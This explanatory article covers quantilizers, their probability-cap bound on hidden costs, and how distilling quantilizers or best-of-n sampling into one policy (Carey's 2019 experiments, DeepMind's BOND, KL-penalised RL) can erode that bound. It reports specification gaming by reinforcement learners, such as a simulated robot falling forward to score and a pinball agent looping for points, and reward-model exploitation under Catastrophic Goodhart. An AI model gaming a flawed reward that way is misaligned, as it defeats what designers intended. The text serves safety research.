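# Loss of output randomness when selected samples are distilled into one policy

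## Quantilizers and the guarantee that depends on their randomness

A quantilizer is a decision rule for AI systems. It picks at random among the better-scoring options in a distribution that its designers trust, whereas an ordinary optimiser picks the highest-scoring option. Jessica Taylor proposed the rule in 2015 and wrote it up for a 2016 AAAI workshop while working at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety non-profit.

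Quantilizers were proposed because designers can rarely write down everything they care about. A system therefore optimises a proxy score, an imperfect measure of what they want, and a proxy that works well on ordinary options can fail badly on extreme ones. MIRI's *New paper*, which announced Taylor's work, gives the example of a program whose task is to make money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash. A weak program would only trade, but a strong one may find strategies that make money and cause a crash.

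### The rule and its cost bound

A quantilizer takes a base distribution γ over the possible actions, a proxy score that ranks them, and a fraction q between 0 and 1. The base distribution might weight each action by how likely a human is to take it. The quantilizer sorts the actions by score and keeps the best ones until together they hold a share q of the base distribution's probability. It then draws one of them at random, in proportion to their probabilities under γ. Carey (2019) points out in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* that this rule ranges from imitation to optimisation. With q = 1 it reproduces the base distribution, and as q approaches 0 it picks the best-scoring action that the base distribution contains.

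In symbols, the quantilizer's policy π gives each kept action the probability γ(a)/q and every other action zero. (An action that straddles the cut-off gets whatever probability is left over, which is never more than γ(a)/q.) So for every action a,

π(a) ≤ γ(a)/q.

This is the probability cap, and the safety guarantee follows from it alone. Let c(a) be any cost that the proxy score overlooks, with the one proviso that c is never negative. Then

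E_π[c] = Σ π(a) c(a)

≤ Σ (γ(a)/q) c(a)

= (1/q) · E_γ[c].

The middle line replaces each probability with its upper bound, which cannot lower the sum because no cost is negative. The result holds even if nobody knows what c is or has ever thought of it. A quantilizer that draws from the top 10% of actions has at most 10 times the expected hidden cost of the base distribution, and one that draws from the top 1% has at most 100 times.

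Suppose there are 1,000 actions, all equally likely under the base distribution, and one of them does 1,000 units of damage that the proxy score does not measure. Sampling from the base distribution picks that action with probability 1/1,000, so the expected damage is 1. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer picks from the ten best-scoring actions with a 10% chance of each. The expected damage falls to zero if the damaging action is not among the ten. If it is, possibly because a flaw in the score raised its rank, the expected damage is 0.1 × 1,000 = 100, the most the guarantee allows.

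If a policy chooses among the same ten actions but puts 90% of its probability on the damaging one, its expected cost is 900. If it always picks the damaging action, the cost is 1,000. Both policies stay within the top ten, but the bound of 100 no longer holds because they don't divide probability evenly among the ten actions.

Taylor also proved that the quantilizer has the highest expected proxy score among all policies whose expected cost is at most 1/q times the base distribution's for every non-negative cost function. Any such policy must obey the cap on each action's probability. If it exceeded the cap on some action a, then under a cost function that is positive only on a, its expected cost would be π(a)/γ(a) times the base distribution's, which is more than 1/q. The highest-scoring policy under these caps gives the best action as much probability as its cap allows, then the next best,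 and so on until the probabilities sum to 1, which is quantilization.

Carey also warns that a policy's worst case has no limit if it gives any probability to an action that the base distribution γ never takes. Where actions form a continuum, this applies to any policy that settles on a single action, including one that chooses the action by a weighted sum of score and resemblance to human demonstrations. Language is not a continuum, but a similar problem arises. A particular answer several hundred words long can have a minute probability under the base distribution, and a model that always gives that answer has multiplied its probability by an enormous factor.

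### When the guarantee is worth having

The bound is the base distribution's expected cost multiplied by 1/q, so it is useful only when that cost is small. If the 1,000 actions had an average hidden cost of 50, the ceiling at q = 0.01 would be 5,000, which is too high to be reassuring. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs*, which extends the idea to sequential decisions, assumes that the unknown cost is non-negative and that its average under a reference distribution is at most 1. The reference distribution defines the domain in which the proxy behaves well, and human choices are the standard candidate for it.

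For language models, the corresponding assumption is about learned scores. Developers often train a reward model, a network that predicts how good people would find an answer, and use it to rank candidates. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) considers the case where this score is roughly right on the language model's typical samples and nowhere else. Best-of-n, a close relative of quantilization with a slightly different distribution, draws n candidates and returns the one with the highest score. In this case, its outputs become less typical as n grows, and their true quality can fall.

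The guarantee also depends on hidden costs never being negative. If the example included another action with a hidden benefit of 1,000, the harm and the benefit would cancel under the base distribution, making the average hidden effect zero. But the proxy may rank the harmful action in the top ten and leave the beneficial one out. The quantilizer would then lose 100 on average, which is more than any multiple of the base distribution's average loss of zero. According to Carey, quantilization gives the best worst-case guarantee when unscored effects can be very bad but only modestly good. When losses have a limit and gains do not, either plain optimisation or plain imitation gives a better guarantee. When neither has a limit, only imitation of the base distribution has any guarantee.

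Repeated choices also weaken the bound. MIRI reports Taylor's finding that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Suppose the damage occurs only if the agent picks the bad action twice in a row. If this happens in one in a million pairs of choices under the base distribution and one in a hundred under the quantilizer, the probability of damage has grown by a factor of 10,000, even though the probability of the bad action in each single choice grew by no more than the limit of 100.

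### Entropy is a rough sign of the cap

Work on trained models seldom reports the cap. It usually reports entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is:

H(π) = −Σ π(a) ln π(a).

Entropy is zero when one action has all the probability and largest when every action is equally likely. Its exponential is easier to interpret because it gives an effective number of options. For example, a policy that divides its probability evenly among ten actions has an effective number of ten. Zucchet and Linderman (2026), in *Divergence controls entropy in distillation*, use the exponential this way for language models, where the options are the tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model could produce next.

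| Policy | Chance of the damaging action | Expected cost | Entropy | Effective number of actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base distribution | 0.1% | 1 | 6.91 | 1,000 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | 10% | 100 | 2.30 | 10 |
| 90% on the damaging action, the rest shared by the other nine | 90% | 900 | 0.54 | 1.7 |
| Damaging action every time | 100% | 1,000 | 0 | 1 |
| 50% on the damaging action, the rest spread over the other 999 | 50% | 500 | 4.15 | 63 |

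Entropy falls as cost rises in the first four rows, but the last row breaks this pattern. Its policy is more than six times as spread out as the quantilizer by this measure, yet has five times the expected cost, because entropy averages over the whole distribution while the cap applies to each action separately. The cap in this example limits each action to a probability of 10%, so any policy that respects it has an effective number of at least ten. An effective number below ten therefore proves that a policy has broken the cap, but a policy can also break the cap with an effective number above ten.

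Low entropy can also be harmless. Suppose the base distribution already gives 99% of its probability to one answer, as a good language model does when asked for two times two. A student that always gives that answer has zero entropy but has raised the answer's probability by only about 1%. The guarantee depends on the ratio π(a)/γ(a), so a fall in entropy is alarming only to the extent that it reflects a rise in that ratio.

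Zucchet and Linderman average entropy over the tokens of an answer, which is convenient to log during training, but the cap must hold for whole answers to limit the harm they do. An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so raising the probability of every token in a 1,000-token answer by 1% makes the answer about 21,000 times as likely. A change that barely affects the token-level average can therefore far exceed a cap of 100.

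### Why anyone would distil a quantilizer

The obvious way to run a quantilizer is to draw candidates from the base distribution, score them, and choose at random among those in the top fraction q. With q = 0.01, each accepted action takes about a hundred draws, even if the cut-off score is known in advance. If it isn't known, the system has to draw a larger batch, perhaps 1,000 candidates, and pick one of the best ten at random. When each candidate is a long answer from a large model, every use takes a lot of computation. *Quantilization*, an entry on LessWrong, the discussion forum where much of this work first appeared, calls the quantilizer more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

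Distillation can reduce the sampling needed for each action. It means training one model, the student, to reproduce the behaviour of another, the teacher. Jin, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, describe the usual attraction, which is that a smaller student costs less to run. The teacher can also be a slow procedure such as the sampler above. Developers run the sampler many times, collect the actions it selects, and train a network on them. Each use then takes one sample from the student instead of a hundred or more from the base model.

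The saving changes what enforces the cap. A sampler enforces it through its own procedure: it can return only what the base distribution proposed, and it chooses among the survivors without favour. A student has no such step. Its probabilities are whatever training left in its weights, and it can satisfy the cap only by having learned the teacher's proportions accurately. If it learns which ten actions are acceptable and forgets that each should come up a tenth of the time, it will still look like a good student by most measures of quality. (Some writers dispute that randomness is what makes quantilizers safe in the first place, but the proof of the cost bound does need the cap.)

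How well a student learns the proportions depends partly on how training measures the mismatch between student and teacher. Most methods use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, which comes in two directions:

forward KL = Σ teacher(a) · ln[teacher(a)/student(a)]

reverse KL = Σ student(a) · ln[student(a)/teacher(a)].

Forward KL weights each discrepancy by how often the teacher takes the action, so it penalises a student for missing actions the teacher takes. Reverse KL weights by how often the student takes the action, so it penalises a student for taking actions the teacher does not. If the teacher is the ten-action quantilizer, a student that always picks the same one of the ten actions has an infinite forward KL, because it gives no probability to the other nine, but its reverse KL is only ln 10, about 2.3. A student that chooses evenly among those ten actions and one that the teacher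 never takes has a forward KL of only about 0.1, but an infinite reverse KL.

Jin and colleagues explain that ordinary supervised training on the teacher's samples amounts to minimising forward KL. They call reverse KL mode-seeking because it encourages a student to concentrate on one of the teacher's likely outputs and ignore the others. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) add, in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, that this contrast holds only when the student is not flexible enough to match its teacher. Both divergences are zero only when the two distributions agree, so a student that matched its teacher exactly would keep the cap under either.

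On tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, researchers can also detect that a model has narrowed by measuring pass@k, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts at a question is correct. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Two models can both average 50% on a test and still differ widely in pass@k. If one always solves the same half of the questions and never solves the rest, its pass@k is 50% for every k. If the other has a 50% chance on every question, its pass@8 is 99.6%. Jin and colleagues saw a smaller effect of this kind when they changed distillation to preserve more of the teacher's spread. On Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open-weight language model, the change raised average accuracy over eight attempts by 1.80 percentage points and pass@8 by 5.05 points.

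Pass@k is still only an indirect measure of lost randomness. It detects lost variety only when that variety would have produced a correct answer that the model now misses, so a model that has collapsed from ten correct solutions to one still scores perfectly for every k. Pass@k also doesn't measure how far any one answer's probability has risen above its base probability.

### The target of training with a KL penalty

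Many of the systems whose outputs narrow in practice are trained by reinforcement learning rather than on a fixed set of selected samples. The model generates outputs, and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that when reward is the only objective, the ideal policy puts all its probability on the single best output. Better exploration or a flawless reward function would not prevent this, because any probability on a second-best output lowers the expected reward.

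Developers therefore commonly subtract a penalty for moving away from the model they started with, which plays the part of the base distribution γ (papers on language models call it the reference policy). The objective becomes

E_π[R] − β · KL(π‖γ),

where R is the reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible policy now has an exact form:

π*(a) = γ(a) · exp(R(a)/β) / Z,

with Z a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* gives a one-line reason.

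This 2026 paper shows that, for any policy π, the gap between the best achievable value of the objective and the value π achieves equals β · KL(π‖π*), so it is zero only when π and π* are the same. Training with a KL penalty is therefore a kind of reverse-KL distillation towards a teacher, π*, that exists only as a formula.

Unlike a quantilizer, this target can turn a small difference in score into a large difference in probability. GX-Chen and colleagues find that when two outputs are equally likely under the reference policy, the ratio of their probabilities in π* is exp((R₁ − R₂)/β). At β = 0.001, a value they describe as common, a difference of 0.1 in reward makes the better output more than 10^43 times as likely. A quantilizer uses the scores only to decide which actions clear the cut-off, and a higher score above the cut-off does not make an action more likely. This makes a quantilizer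 closer to the yes-or-no filter that Korbak and colleagues discuss, which removes unacceptable outputs and leaves the relative probabilities of the rest unchanged.

In the running example, the expected cost depends strongly on β. If the damaging action scores 1.0, the other nine of the top ten score 0.9, and the remaining 990 score zero, then at β = 1 the penalty dominates and the optimal policy has an expected cost of about 2.7. Changing only β raises the expected cost to 230 at β = 0.1, already above the quantilizer's 100, and to 943 at β = 0.02. If rewards have a limited range, a fixed β implies an upper bound on π*(a)/γ(a), but that bound grows exponentially as β shrinks.

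A small KL from the base distribution also doesn't imply a small ratio for every action. The policy that puts half its probability on the damaging action and spreads the rest has a KL of 2.8 from the base, while the quantilizer's is 4.6. A KL penalty therefore penalizes that policy less than the quantilizer, even though its expected cost is 500. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a related general result. When the errors in a reward function are heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous errors are rare but not rare enough to ignore, some policies reach arbitrarily high reward under a KL penalty while being no more useful than the base model. The probability cap prevents this by limiting the expected error to 1/q times its average under the base distribution. Kwa and colleagues measured reward models whose errors appeared to be light-tailed, in which case a KL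 penalty works much better, but they expect that future sources of reward could be heavy-tailed.

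## Quantilizers trained by imitation: Carey's 2019 experiments

The first half of Ryan Carey's paper presents theorems on when quantilization gives the best guarantee. For the second half, Carey, then at Oxford University, took records of people playing three simulated games, kept those with the highest proxy scores, and trained neural networks to imitate them. No sampler ran after training, so this is an early case of a quantilizer distilled into a policy. Carey wanted to know whether such networks avoid specification gaming, in which a system scores well on its stated reward in a way the designer did not want.

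Carey's paper was probably a workshop paper, although it carries the header of a full conference paper at ICLR 2019 (the International Conference on Learning Representations). A Cambridge reading group that discussed it in May 2019 listed it under the conference's Safe Machine Learning workshop, and the header is most likely left over from the conference template.

### Three games with flawed rewards

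Carey created each task by changing only the reward in an environment from OpenAI Gym, a standard collection of test problems for reinforcement learning. The agent receives a proxy reward, and the experimenter judges the agent's performance by a true reward that it does not receive.

| Task | Proxy reward | True reward | What reinforcement learning on the proxy produced | Human demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
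| Mountain Car (a car between two hills) | How far right the car is at each time step | −1 for every time step until the finish | The car stays on the right-hand hill and never goes to the finish line | 901 |
| Hopper (a simulated one-legged robot) | Average forward lean over the episode | One point per time step, plus distance travelled | The robot leans forward and falls over | 3,835 |
| Video Pinball (an Atari game) | In-game score | Score minus a penalty for time the ball spends between the upper-right bumpers | The ball bounces between those bumpers indefinitely | 380 |

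Carey played Mountain Car by hand and split about four hours of Hopper play with a student volunteer. The paper lists 1,462 Hopper demonstrations by one of them and 2,273 by the other, which add up to 100 fewer than its stated total. The pinball games came from the Atari Grand Challenge, an existing dataset of human play.

Carey ranked the demonstrations by their total proxy reward, kept the top fraction q, and trained a network on them by behavioural cloning, which is ordinary supervised learning with what the player saw as the input and what the player did as the target. The plain imitator (q = 1) learned from all the demonstrations. The networks were small even for 2019, with two layers of 20 units for Mountain Car and Hopper and a standard image-processing network for pinball. The results cover q = 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01, with five training runs each, although the methods section gives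 a range of 0.125 to 0.5.

### Better than reinforcement learning, not always better than imitation

The quantilizers earned more true reward than the reinforcement learners in all three tasks. Each reinforcement learner reached a high proxy score by exploiting flaws in the proxy, but did badly on what the designer wanted.

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, had found the same advantage in a simpler setting. Their grid had one to four good tiles worth 0.9 each and one corrupt tile that displayed a reward of 1 but was worth nothing. Their quantilising agent matched an ordinary reinforcement learner on displayed reward and far exceeded it on true reward, with much more variance. Some variance is unavoidable when the choice is random, since an agent that picks evenly between one good tile and the corrupt one ends up with either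 0.9 or nothing.

Carey's results were weaker against plain imitation. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 did substantially better than the imitator, but quantilizers with larger q barely improved on it. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator. The abstract's claim that quantilization outperforms the baselines therefore holds against reinforcement learning in every task, but against imitation only in Hopper.

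Contrary to what the theory would predict, quantilization did best in Hopper, where no guarantee applies. Of the three tasks, only Video Pinball meets the condition for the guarantee, because its hidden term is a penalty and can never be positive. Carey had expected the Hopper gain because people who leaned further forward also tended to hop better, so the filter selected demonstrations that were better by the true reward too. The gain is therefore evidence that the filter was good, but little evidence about the effect of the probability cap.

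Even where the guarantee applies, imitation can be the better choice. Let k be the average hidden loss in the demonstrations. A quantilizer's guaranteed performance is its expected proxy reward minus k/q. Lowering q from 1 (pure imitation) to 0.5 raises the possible hidden loss from k to 2k, so it improves the guarantee only if the proxy reward rises by more than k. At q = 0.01, the proxy reward must exceed imitation's by more than 99k. Carey's companion post, *when to use quantilization*, concludes that quantilization is better than imitation only when some fairly common group of actions scores much better than average.

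A shortage of data may also explain part of the result. The top 1% of the demonstrations is about nine episodes of Mountain Car and four games of pinball, which is very little to train a network on. *Real World Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realistic Data Source* (2022) reports a similar effect on physical robots, even when far less of the data was discarded. On a reaching task, cloning the best 90% of trajectories scored 0.899 and cloning all of them scored 0.924. On the hardest task, the best half scored 0.723 and the full set 0.818. The full set scored higher each time, but the gaps were smaller than the spread of scores, so they are only suggestive.

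### From the exact quantilizer to the network

Carey gives two reasons why the theory might not apply to the trained networks. The learner has only a sample from the base distribution, and the guarantee holds only for an exact quantilizer, which the network approximates.

Sample size matters because the cap concerns rare events. Suppose one trajectory in 10,000 under the base distribution is a disaster with a superb proxy score. A set of 901 demonstrations will probably not include it. In the 9% of cases where it does, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 chooses among nine trajectories and picks the disaster one time in nine, which is about 1,100 times its base probability and exceeds the cap of 100 times. The cap still holds on average over all the datasets Carey might have gathered, but a developer usually gathers one dataset and runs the resulting network many times.

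Approximation also causes problems. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, point out that an imitator in a new situation has too little information to rule out every action the demonstrator would never take, so it leaves some probability on those actions. Suppose it gives 1 in 1,000 to an action the demonstrator never takes. The forward KL from demonstrator to imitator is then only about 0.001, which looks like excellent imitation. If a developer used this imitator as the base distribution for a quantilizer with q = 0.01, the action's probability could rise to 1 in 10. Carey avoided this amplification by filtering before imitating, so no later step selects among the network's mistakes.

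### How averaging removed the randomness in Hopper

In Hopper, the randomness disappeared at the last step, after the networks had made their predictions. The robot has three joints, and the simulator accepts any force within a range at each one, but the players' keyboard allowed only −1, 0 or +1. Carey trained one network per joint to predict the probability that the player would choose each setting. The controller then applied the expected value of the setting rather than drawing one at random from those probabilities.

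If the network assigns a probability of 70% to +1 and 30% to −1, the controller always pushes with a force of 0.4, which no player could have produced from the keyboard. The controller's entropy is zero whatever the network has learned.

Averaging safe demonstrations can produce an unsafe action. Suppose a car is heading for an obstacle, and half of the kept demonstrations steer fully left (−1) while the other half steer fully right (+1). Both are safe, but their average is 0, which is straight ahead and which no demonstrator chose. The expected harm of the base distribution is zero, so the quantilizer's bound on expected harm is also zero. If a crash counts as 1,000 units of harm, the averaging controller causes 1,000 units on every run.

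Networks trained to minimise squared error produce the same average without a separate averaging step. For a prediction m, the expected error in this example is ½(m − 1)² + ½(m + 1)² = m² + 1, which is smallest at m = 0. Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* that the mean of several separate groups of valid actions typically belongs to none of them. In practice a network may also settle on one group, as Machado and Antonelo (2026) observe in *Diffusion-2BC*, their work on simulated driving. Averaging is much worse for the guarantee than settling on one side, because a student that steers straight ahead has no bound on its expected cost. A student that always steers left has doubled the probability of steering left, so its bound doubles from 1/q to 2/q times the base distribution's expected cost.

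Carey's theorem on actions outside the base distribution applies here. Its one-line proof sets the hidden reward to −m for an action that no demonstrator takes and to zero for every other action. The demonstrations then incur no hidden loss, however large m is, while a policy that always takes that action loses m. A force of 0.4 is such an action, and so is any fixed output when demonstrators' actions vary over a continuum.

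Hopper was not the worst case that the theorem describes. Pushing a joint at 0.4 may have roughly the same effect as a mixture of stronger pushes, and Carey's best result came from this controller. Datres and colleagues similarly found that demonstrators in standard robot simulations seldom do clearly different things in the same situation, and that networks that predict a single action remain competitive. Good scores on such tasks therefore can't show that a network has kept its teacher's randomness.

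Sampling actions from the three Hopper networks would have kept more of the randomness, but would not have restored the quantilizer. Suppose players push two joints either both forwards or both backwards, equally often. Separate networks learn that each joint goes forwards half the time. If the controller then samples each joint independently, half of its moves push the joints in opposite directions. No player did this, so those moves lie outside the base distribution, even though the controller's output has high entropy.

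Newer imitation methods represent the whole action jointly. A diffusion policy starts from random noise and removes it in steps until an action remains, so different noise can lead to a left turn or a right turn. On Claw, a test in which several answers are valid, Machado and Antonelo's version cut the error by 85% compared with a network that gives one fixed answer. Datres and colleagues show that the map from noise to action can cover groups of actions that lie far apart only if it changes very sharply or sends some of the noise to actions in between. Even a small probability on these in-between actions removes the worst-case bound.

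### Quantilizing a whole policy or each step

An episode of any of these games consists of many decisions, so the theorems hold only if "action" is defined correctly. Carey defines an action as an entire policy for playing the game, with rewards summed over the episode. The exact quantilizer randomly chooses one policy at the start and follows it to the end, so its cap of 1/q applies to the whole episode.

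Quantilizing every step separately would give a far weaker guarantee, because the caps multiply over the steps:

π(a₁, …, a_T) ≤ (1/q)^T · γ(a₁, …, a_T).

Applying a quantilizer with q = 0.1 at each of ten steps can make a sequence 10 billion times as likely as under the base distribution, compared with 10 times if the quantilizer selects whole episodes. The KL divergence grows more slowly because it is the expected logarithm of this ratio. Cohen and colleagues note that the divergence over an agent's lifetime is the expected sum of the divergences at each step.

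Carey ranked complete episodes, which is the right unit for selection, but the network learned and acted one step at a time. This would do no damage if the network matched the action probabilities of the kept episodes given everything that had happened so far, because multiplying those probabilities together would reproduce the exact quantilizer, including its cap. The bound can fail when the network sees only the present. Suppose half of the kept episodes turn left at two successive junctions and the other half turn right at both. At the second junction, a network without memory can't tell which way it turned at the first, so half of its runs combine a left with a right, which no demonstrator did. This is harmless if the hidden harm from each junction adds up, because each turn is as frequent as before, but the bound no longer holds if the harm comes from the combination.

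Small errors also compound. Machado and Antonelo describe how a slight mistake takes a vehicle into situations that no demonstration covers, where the network's predictions can quickly get worse.

### What has followed

Nobody appears to have published a replication of the three experiments. They used networks of 20 units, so they are now mainly of historical interest. When Cohen and colleagues reviewed related work in 2024, the only investigations of quantilization they named were Taylor's, Everitt's and Carey's. *MONA* (2025), which proposes a different defence against reward hacking, lists quantilization in a table of alternatives, with the shortcoming that it is hard to assess what counts as "good enough".

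Filtering trajectories and then cloning them has received more attention under other names. *Decision Transformer* (2021) introduced this approach as Percentile Behavior Cloning, a baseline for a method that learns from all the data and gives the network a target return. That method beat every version of the baseline in most of the games tested. *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (2022) attributes the likely advantage to the trajectories that filtering discards, which can still contain useful information about how the environment works. *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) revisited the approach as Filtered Behavior Cloning, which keeps only successful trajectories or those with the highest final returns.

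These studies rank trajectories by the return the policy is meant to maximise, so they test how well filtered imitation performs, not whether it resists a flawed proxy. *Decision Transformer* notes that finding the best percentage to keep requires trying the resulting policies in the environment and comparing their returns. Choosing q for a quantilizer would require the same comparison using the true reward, which the designer is unable to write down.

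## Distilling best-of-n sampling: Google DeepMind's BOND

Best-of-n sampling, which returns the top-scoring of n answers, is language-model developers' version of Carey's filter. It works well, but each reply takes n times as much computation as an ordinary one. In *BOND* (Best-of-N Distillation), Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2025) of Google DeepMind trained models to produce in one sample what best-of-n produces in n. They derived the exact distribution of the teacher, best-of-n sampling, before training on it, so we can work out what cap applies to the teacher and where a student can depart from it.

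### The exact distribution

For a given prompt and answer y, let p<(y) be the chance that a random answer from the base distribution scores below y, and let p≤(y) be the chance that it scores no higher than y. Sessa and colleagues assume that no two answers tie, so p≤(y) exceeds p<(y) by γ(y), the chance of drawing y itself.

If best-of-n returns y, then y came up for the first time at some position i among the n draws. The i − 1 draws before it all scored below y, and the n − i draws after it scored no higher than y. The chance of this is p<(y)^(i−1) · γ(y) · p≤(y)^(n−i). Adding up the n possible positions and taking out the common factor gives

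π_n(y) = γ(y) · p≤(y)^(n−1) · Σ [p<(y)/p≤(y)]^(i−1),

where i runs from 1 to n. Best-of-n therefore multiplies each answer's base probability by two factors. The first, p≤(y)^(n−1), penalises answers that rank low. For a median answer with n = 10 it is 0.5^9, or about 0.002. The second factor, the sum, corrects for the chance of drawing y more than once. It equals 1 for the worst answer, which best-of-n returns only after drawing it n times in a row, and it is close to n for a good answer that the base model rarely gives.

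Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) give a shorter form of the same distribution in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*:

π_n(y) = p≤(y)^n − p<(y)^n.

This is the chance that all n draws score no higher than y, minus the chance that they all score lower.

### The same cap as a quantilizer

The first factor is never more than 1 and the second is never more than n, so

π_n(y) ≤ n · γ(y).

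This is the probability cap of a quantilizer with q = 1/n so, as before, best-of-n has at most n times the base distribution's expected hidden cost. The cap also follows directly from the sampling procedure, because best-of-n can return only an answer that it drew, and the chance that y appears among n draws is at most n · γ(y). The same reasoning covers any rule for choosing among n candidates. For example, *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proposes picking one of the n at random, with odds that rise exponentially with the score, and this sampler also has a cap of n.

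However, best-of-n raises probability by the full factor of n only for answers at the very top of the range. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) gives the ratio of best-of-n to the base distribution as n · p≤(y)^(n−1) when no single answer has appreciable probability. With the 1,000 equally likely actions of the running example, the two samplers compare as follows.

| Action's rank by proxy score | Probability under the quantilizer, q = 0.01 | Probability under best-of-100 |
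|---|---|---|
| 1st | 10% | 9.5% |
| 10th | 10% | 3.9% |
| 11th | 0 | 3.5% |
| 50th | 0 | 0.07% |

If a flaw in the score ranks the damaging action first, best-of-100 has an expected cost of 95, close to the quantilizer's 100. If the damaging action ranks tenth, the expected cost of best-of-100 is 39, while the quantilizer's is still 100. Best-of-100 also spreads its choices more widely, with an effective number of about 27 actions compared with the quantilizer's ten.

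Beirami and colleagues compare best-of-n with a procedure they call rewind-and-repeat, which draws answers until one reaches a set score. This is effectively a quantilizer, with q equal to the chance that a single draw reaches the score. Its answer beats a fresh one from the base model with probability 1 − q/2, while best-of-n wins at most n/(n+1) of the time. With q = 0.01 and n = 100, the quantilizer wins 99.5% of the time and best-of-n at most 99.0%, consistent with Taylor's theorem that no policy under the same cap scores higher than the quantilizer.

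Beirami and colleagues nevertheless find that best-of-n offers the better trade-off, because they measure drift from the base model by KL divergence. The quantilizer's KL from the base is ln(1/q), or 4.6 here, while best-of-100's is about 3.6. Which sampler looks more cautious depends on whether the limit is on the largest ratio or the average logarithm of the ratio.

### The KL formula and its correction

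The figure of 3.6 comes from a formula that many papers on language models use for the KL divergence between best-of-n and its base model:

KL(π_n‖γ) = ln n − (n−1)/n.

To derive the formula, let u be the share of base answers that score no higher than the winner. If every answer is very rare, the winner's ratio is n · u^(n−1), and its logarithm is ln n + (n−1) · ln u. The average of ln u over winners is −1/n, so the average logarithm is ln n − (n−1)/n.

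Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula is only an upper bound. Their counterexample has two equally likely answers, one better than the other. Best-of-n returns the worse answer only if all n draws produce it, which has probability 1/2^n. As n grows, the true KL approaches ln 2, about 0.69, from below, while the formula's value grows without limit. The formula is accurate when the base model is unlikely to give the same answer twice in n draws, but too high when the best answer is common enough to turn up repeatedly. With Google's open-weight 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, the bound was already loose at n = 20 for a question like the capital of France.

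The two-answer case also shows that a loss of entropy can be harmless. Best-of-10 gives the better answer 99.9% of the time, so almost no randomness remains, but that answer's probability has only doubled, far less than the tenfold increase the cap allows.

### What the student learns from

Sessa and colleagues show that best-of-n is also the optimal policy for reinforcement learning with a particular reward and a KL penalty of strength 1/(n−1). The reward is ln p≤(y), the logarithm of the answer's quantile, plus a small correction for repeated draws. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024) reached a similar result in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*.

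This reward depends only on how answers rank, so stretching the reward model's scale doesn't affect it. It also has a maximum. Moving from the 1st percentile to the median raises the reward by 3.9, while moving from the median to the top raises it by only 0.7, so the incentive is mainly to avoid bad answers. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that both features make it harder to exploit flaws in the reward model. The features also limit how far the target can concentrate. With n = 100, the top-ranked answer gains only about 2.7 times as much probability, relative to its base probability, as one at the 99th percentile. In GX-Chen and colleagues' example of an ordinary reward with a weak penalty, the factor was more than 10^43.

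Training requires an estimate of each answer's quantile. The simplest method is to draw several answers from the base model for the same prompt and calculate the share that score no higher. Sessa and colleagues used 16 draws in their first experiments, and found that a network trained to predict the quantile did about as well. Errors matter more as n grows because an answer's target probability depends on its quantile raised to the power n − 1. Estimating a quantile of 0.95 as 0.90 cuts that probability by slightly more than half at n = 16, but by a factor of about 200 at n = 100.

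The student then learns from two kinds of sample. For the forward KL, the trainer runs best-of-n and fine-tunes the student on the winners, as Carey did with high-scoring games. This is expensive for large n because each training example takes n draws. For the reverse KL, the student writes an answer of its own. Its reward is

ln p≤(y) − (1/(n−1)) · ln[π(y)/γ(y)],

the estimated log quantile minus a penalty for having raised the answer's probability above its base level. The trainer makes the answer more likely if this reward is above the average for the other answers in the batch, and less likely if it is below. This is an ordinary policy gradient, the standard method for training a policy by reinforcement learning.

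In this second part, Sessa and colleagues leave out the correction for repeated draws because it made little difference. The target becomes γ(y) · p≤(y)^(n−1), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. The cap on the target still holds. Before rescaling, the probabilities add up to at least 1/n (the area under u^(n−1) between 0 and 1), so rescaling multiplies them by at most n.

The full loss is a weighted average of the two divergences, which Sessa and colleagues call the Jeffreys divergence:

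(1 − w) · forward KL + w · reverse KL.

They chose a mixture because forward KL can leave a student too spread out and reverse KL can make its entropy collapse.

### The summarisation test

Sessa and colleagues compared mixture weights of 0, 0.5 and 1 for n = 4, 8 and 16 on XSum, a standard summarisation task. The student was a version of T5, an older Google language model, and the reward model scored each summary on whether it followed from the source text.

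Training on an equal mixture of forward and reverse KL reduced both divergences from the best-of-n distribution, while training on either one alone did not reduce both. The mixture kept the student closer to the whole distribution than pure reverse KL, which is mode-seeking, and raised the average log quantile of the student's summaries about as much. Pure forward KL raised it less.

Closeness to this teacher is worth more than closeness to the base model because the teacher itself obeys the cap. The useful quantity is the amount of probability that the student places above the cap:

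excess = Σ max(π(y) − n · γ(y), 0).

*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) uses this quantity, with a general limit M in place of n, to measure how far one policy diverges from another. If no answer has a cost above C, the student's expected cost is at most n times the base distribution's expected cost, plus C times the excess. In the running example, suppose a student copies the quantilizer 99% of the time and takes the damaging action the other 1%. It then takes that action with probability 10.9%, so the excess is 0.9% and the expected cost is 109 instead of 100.

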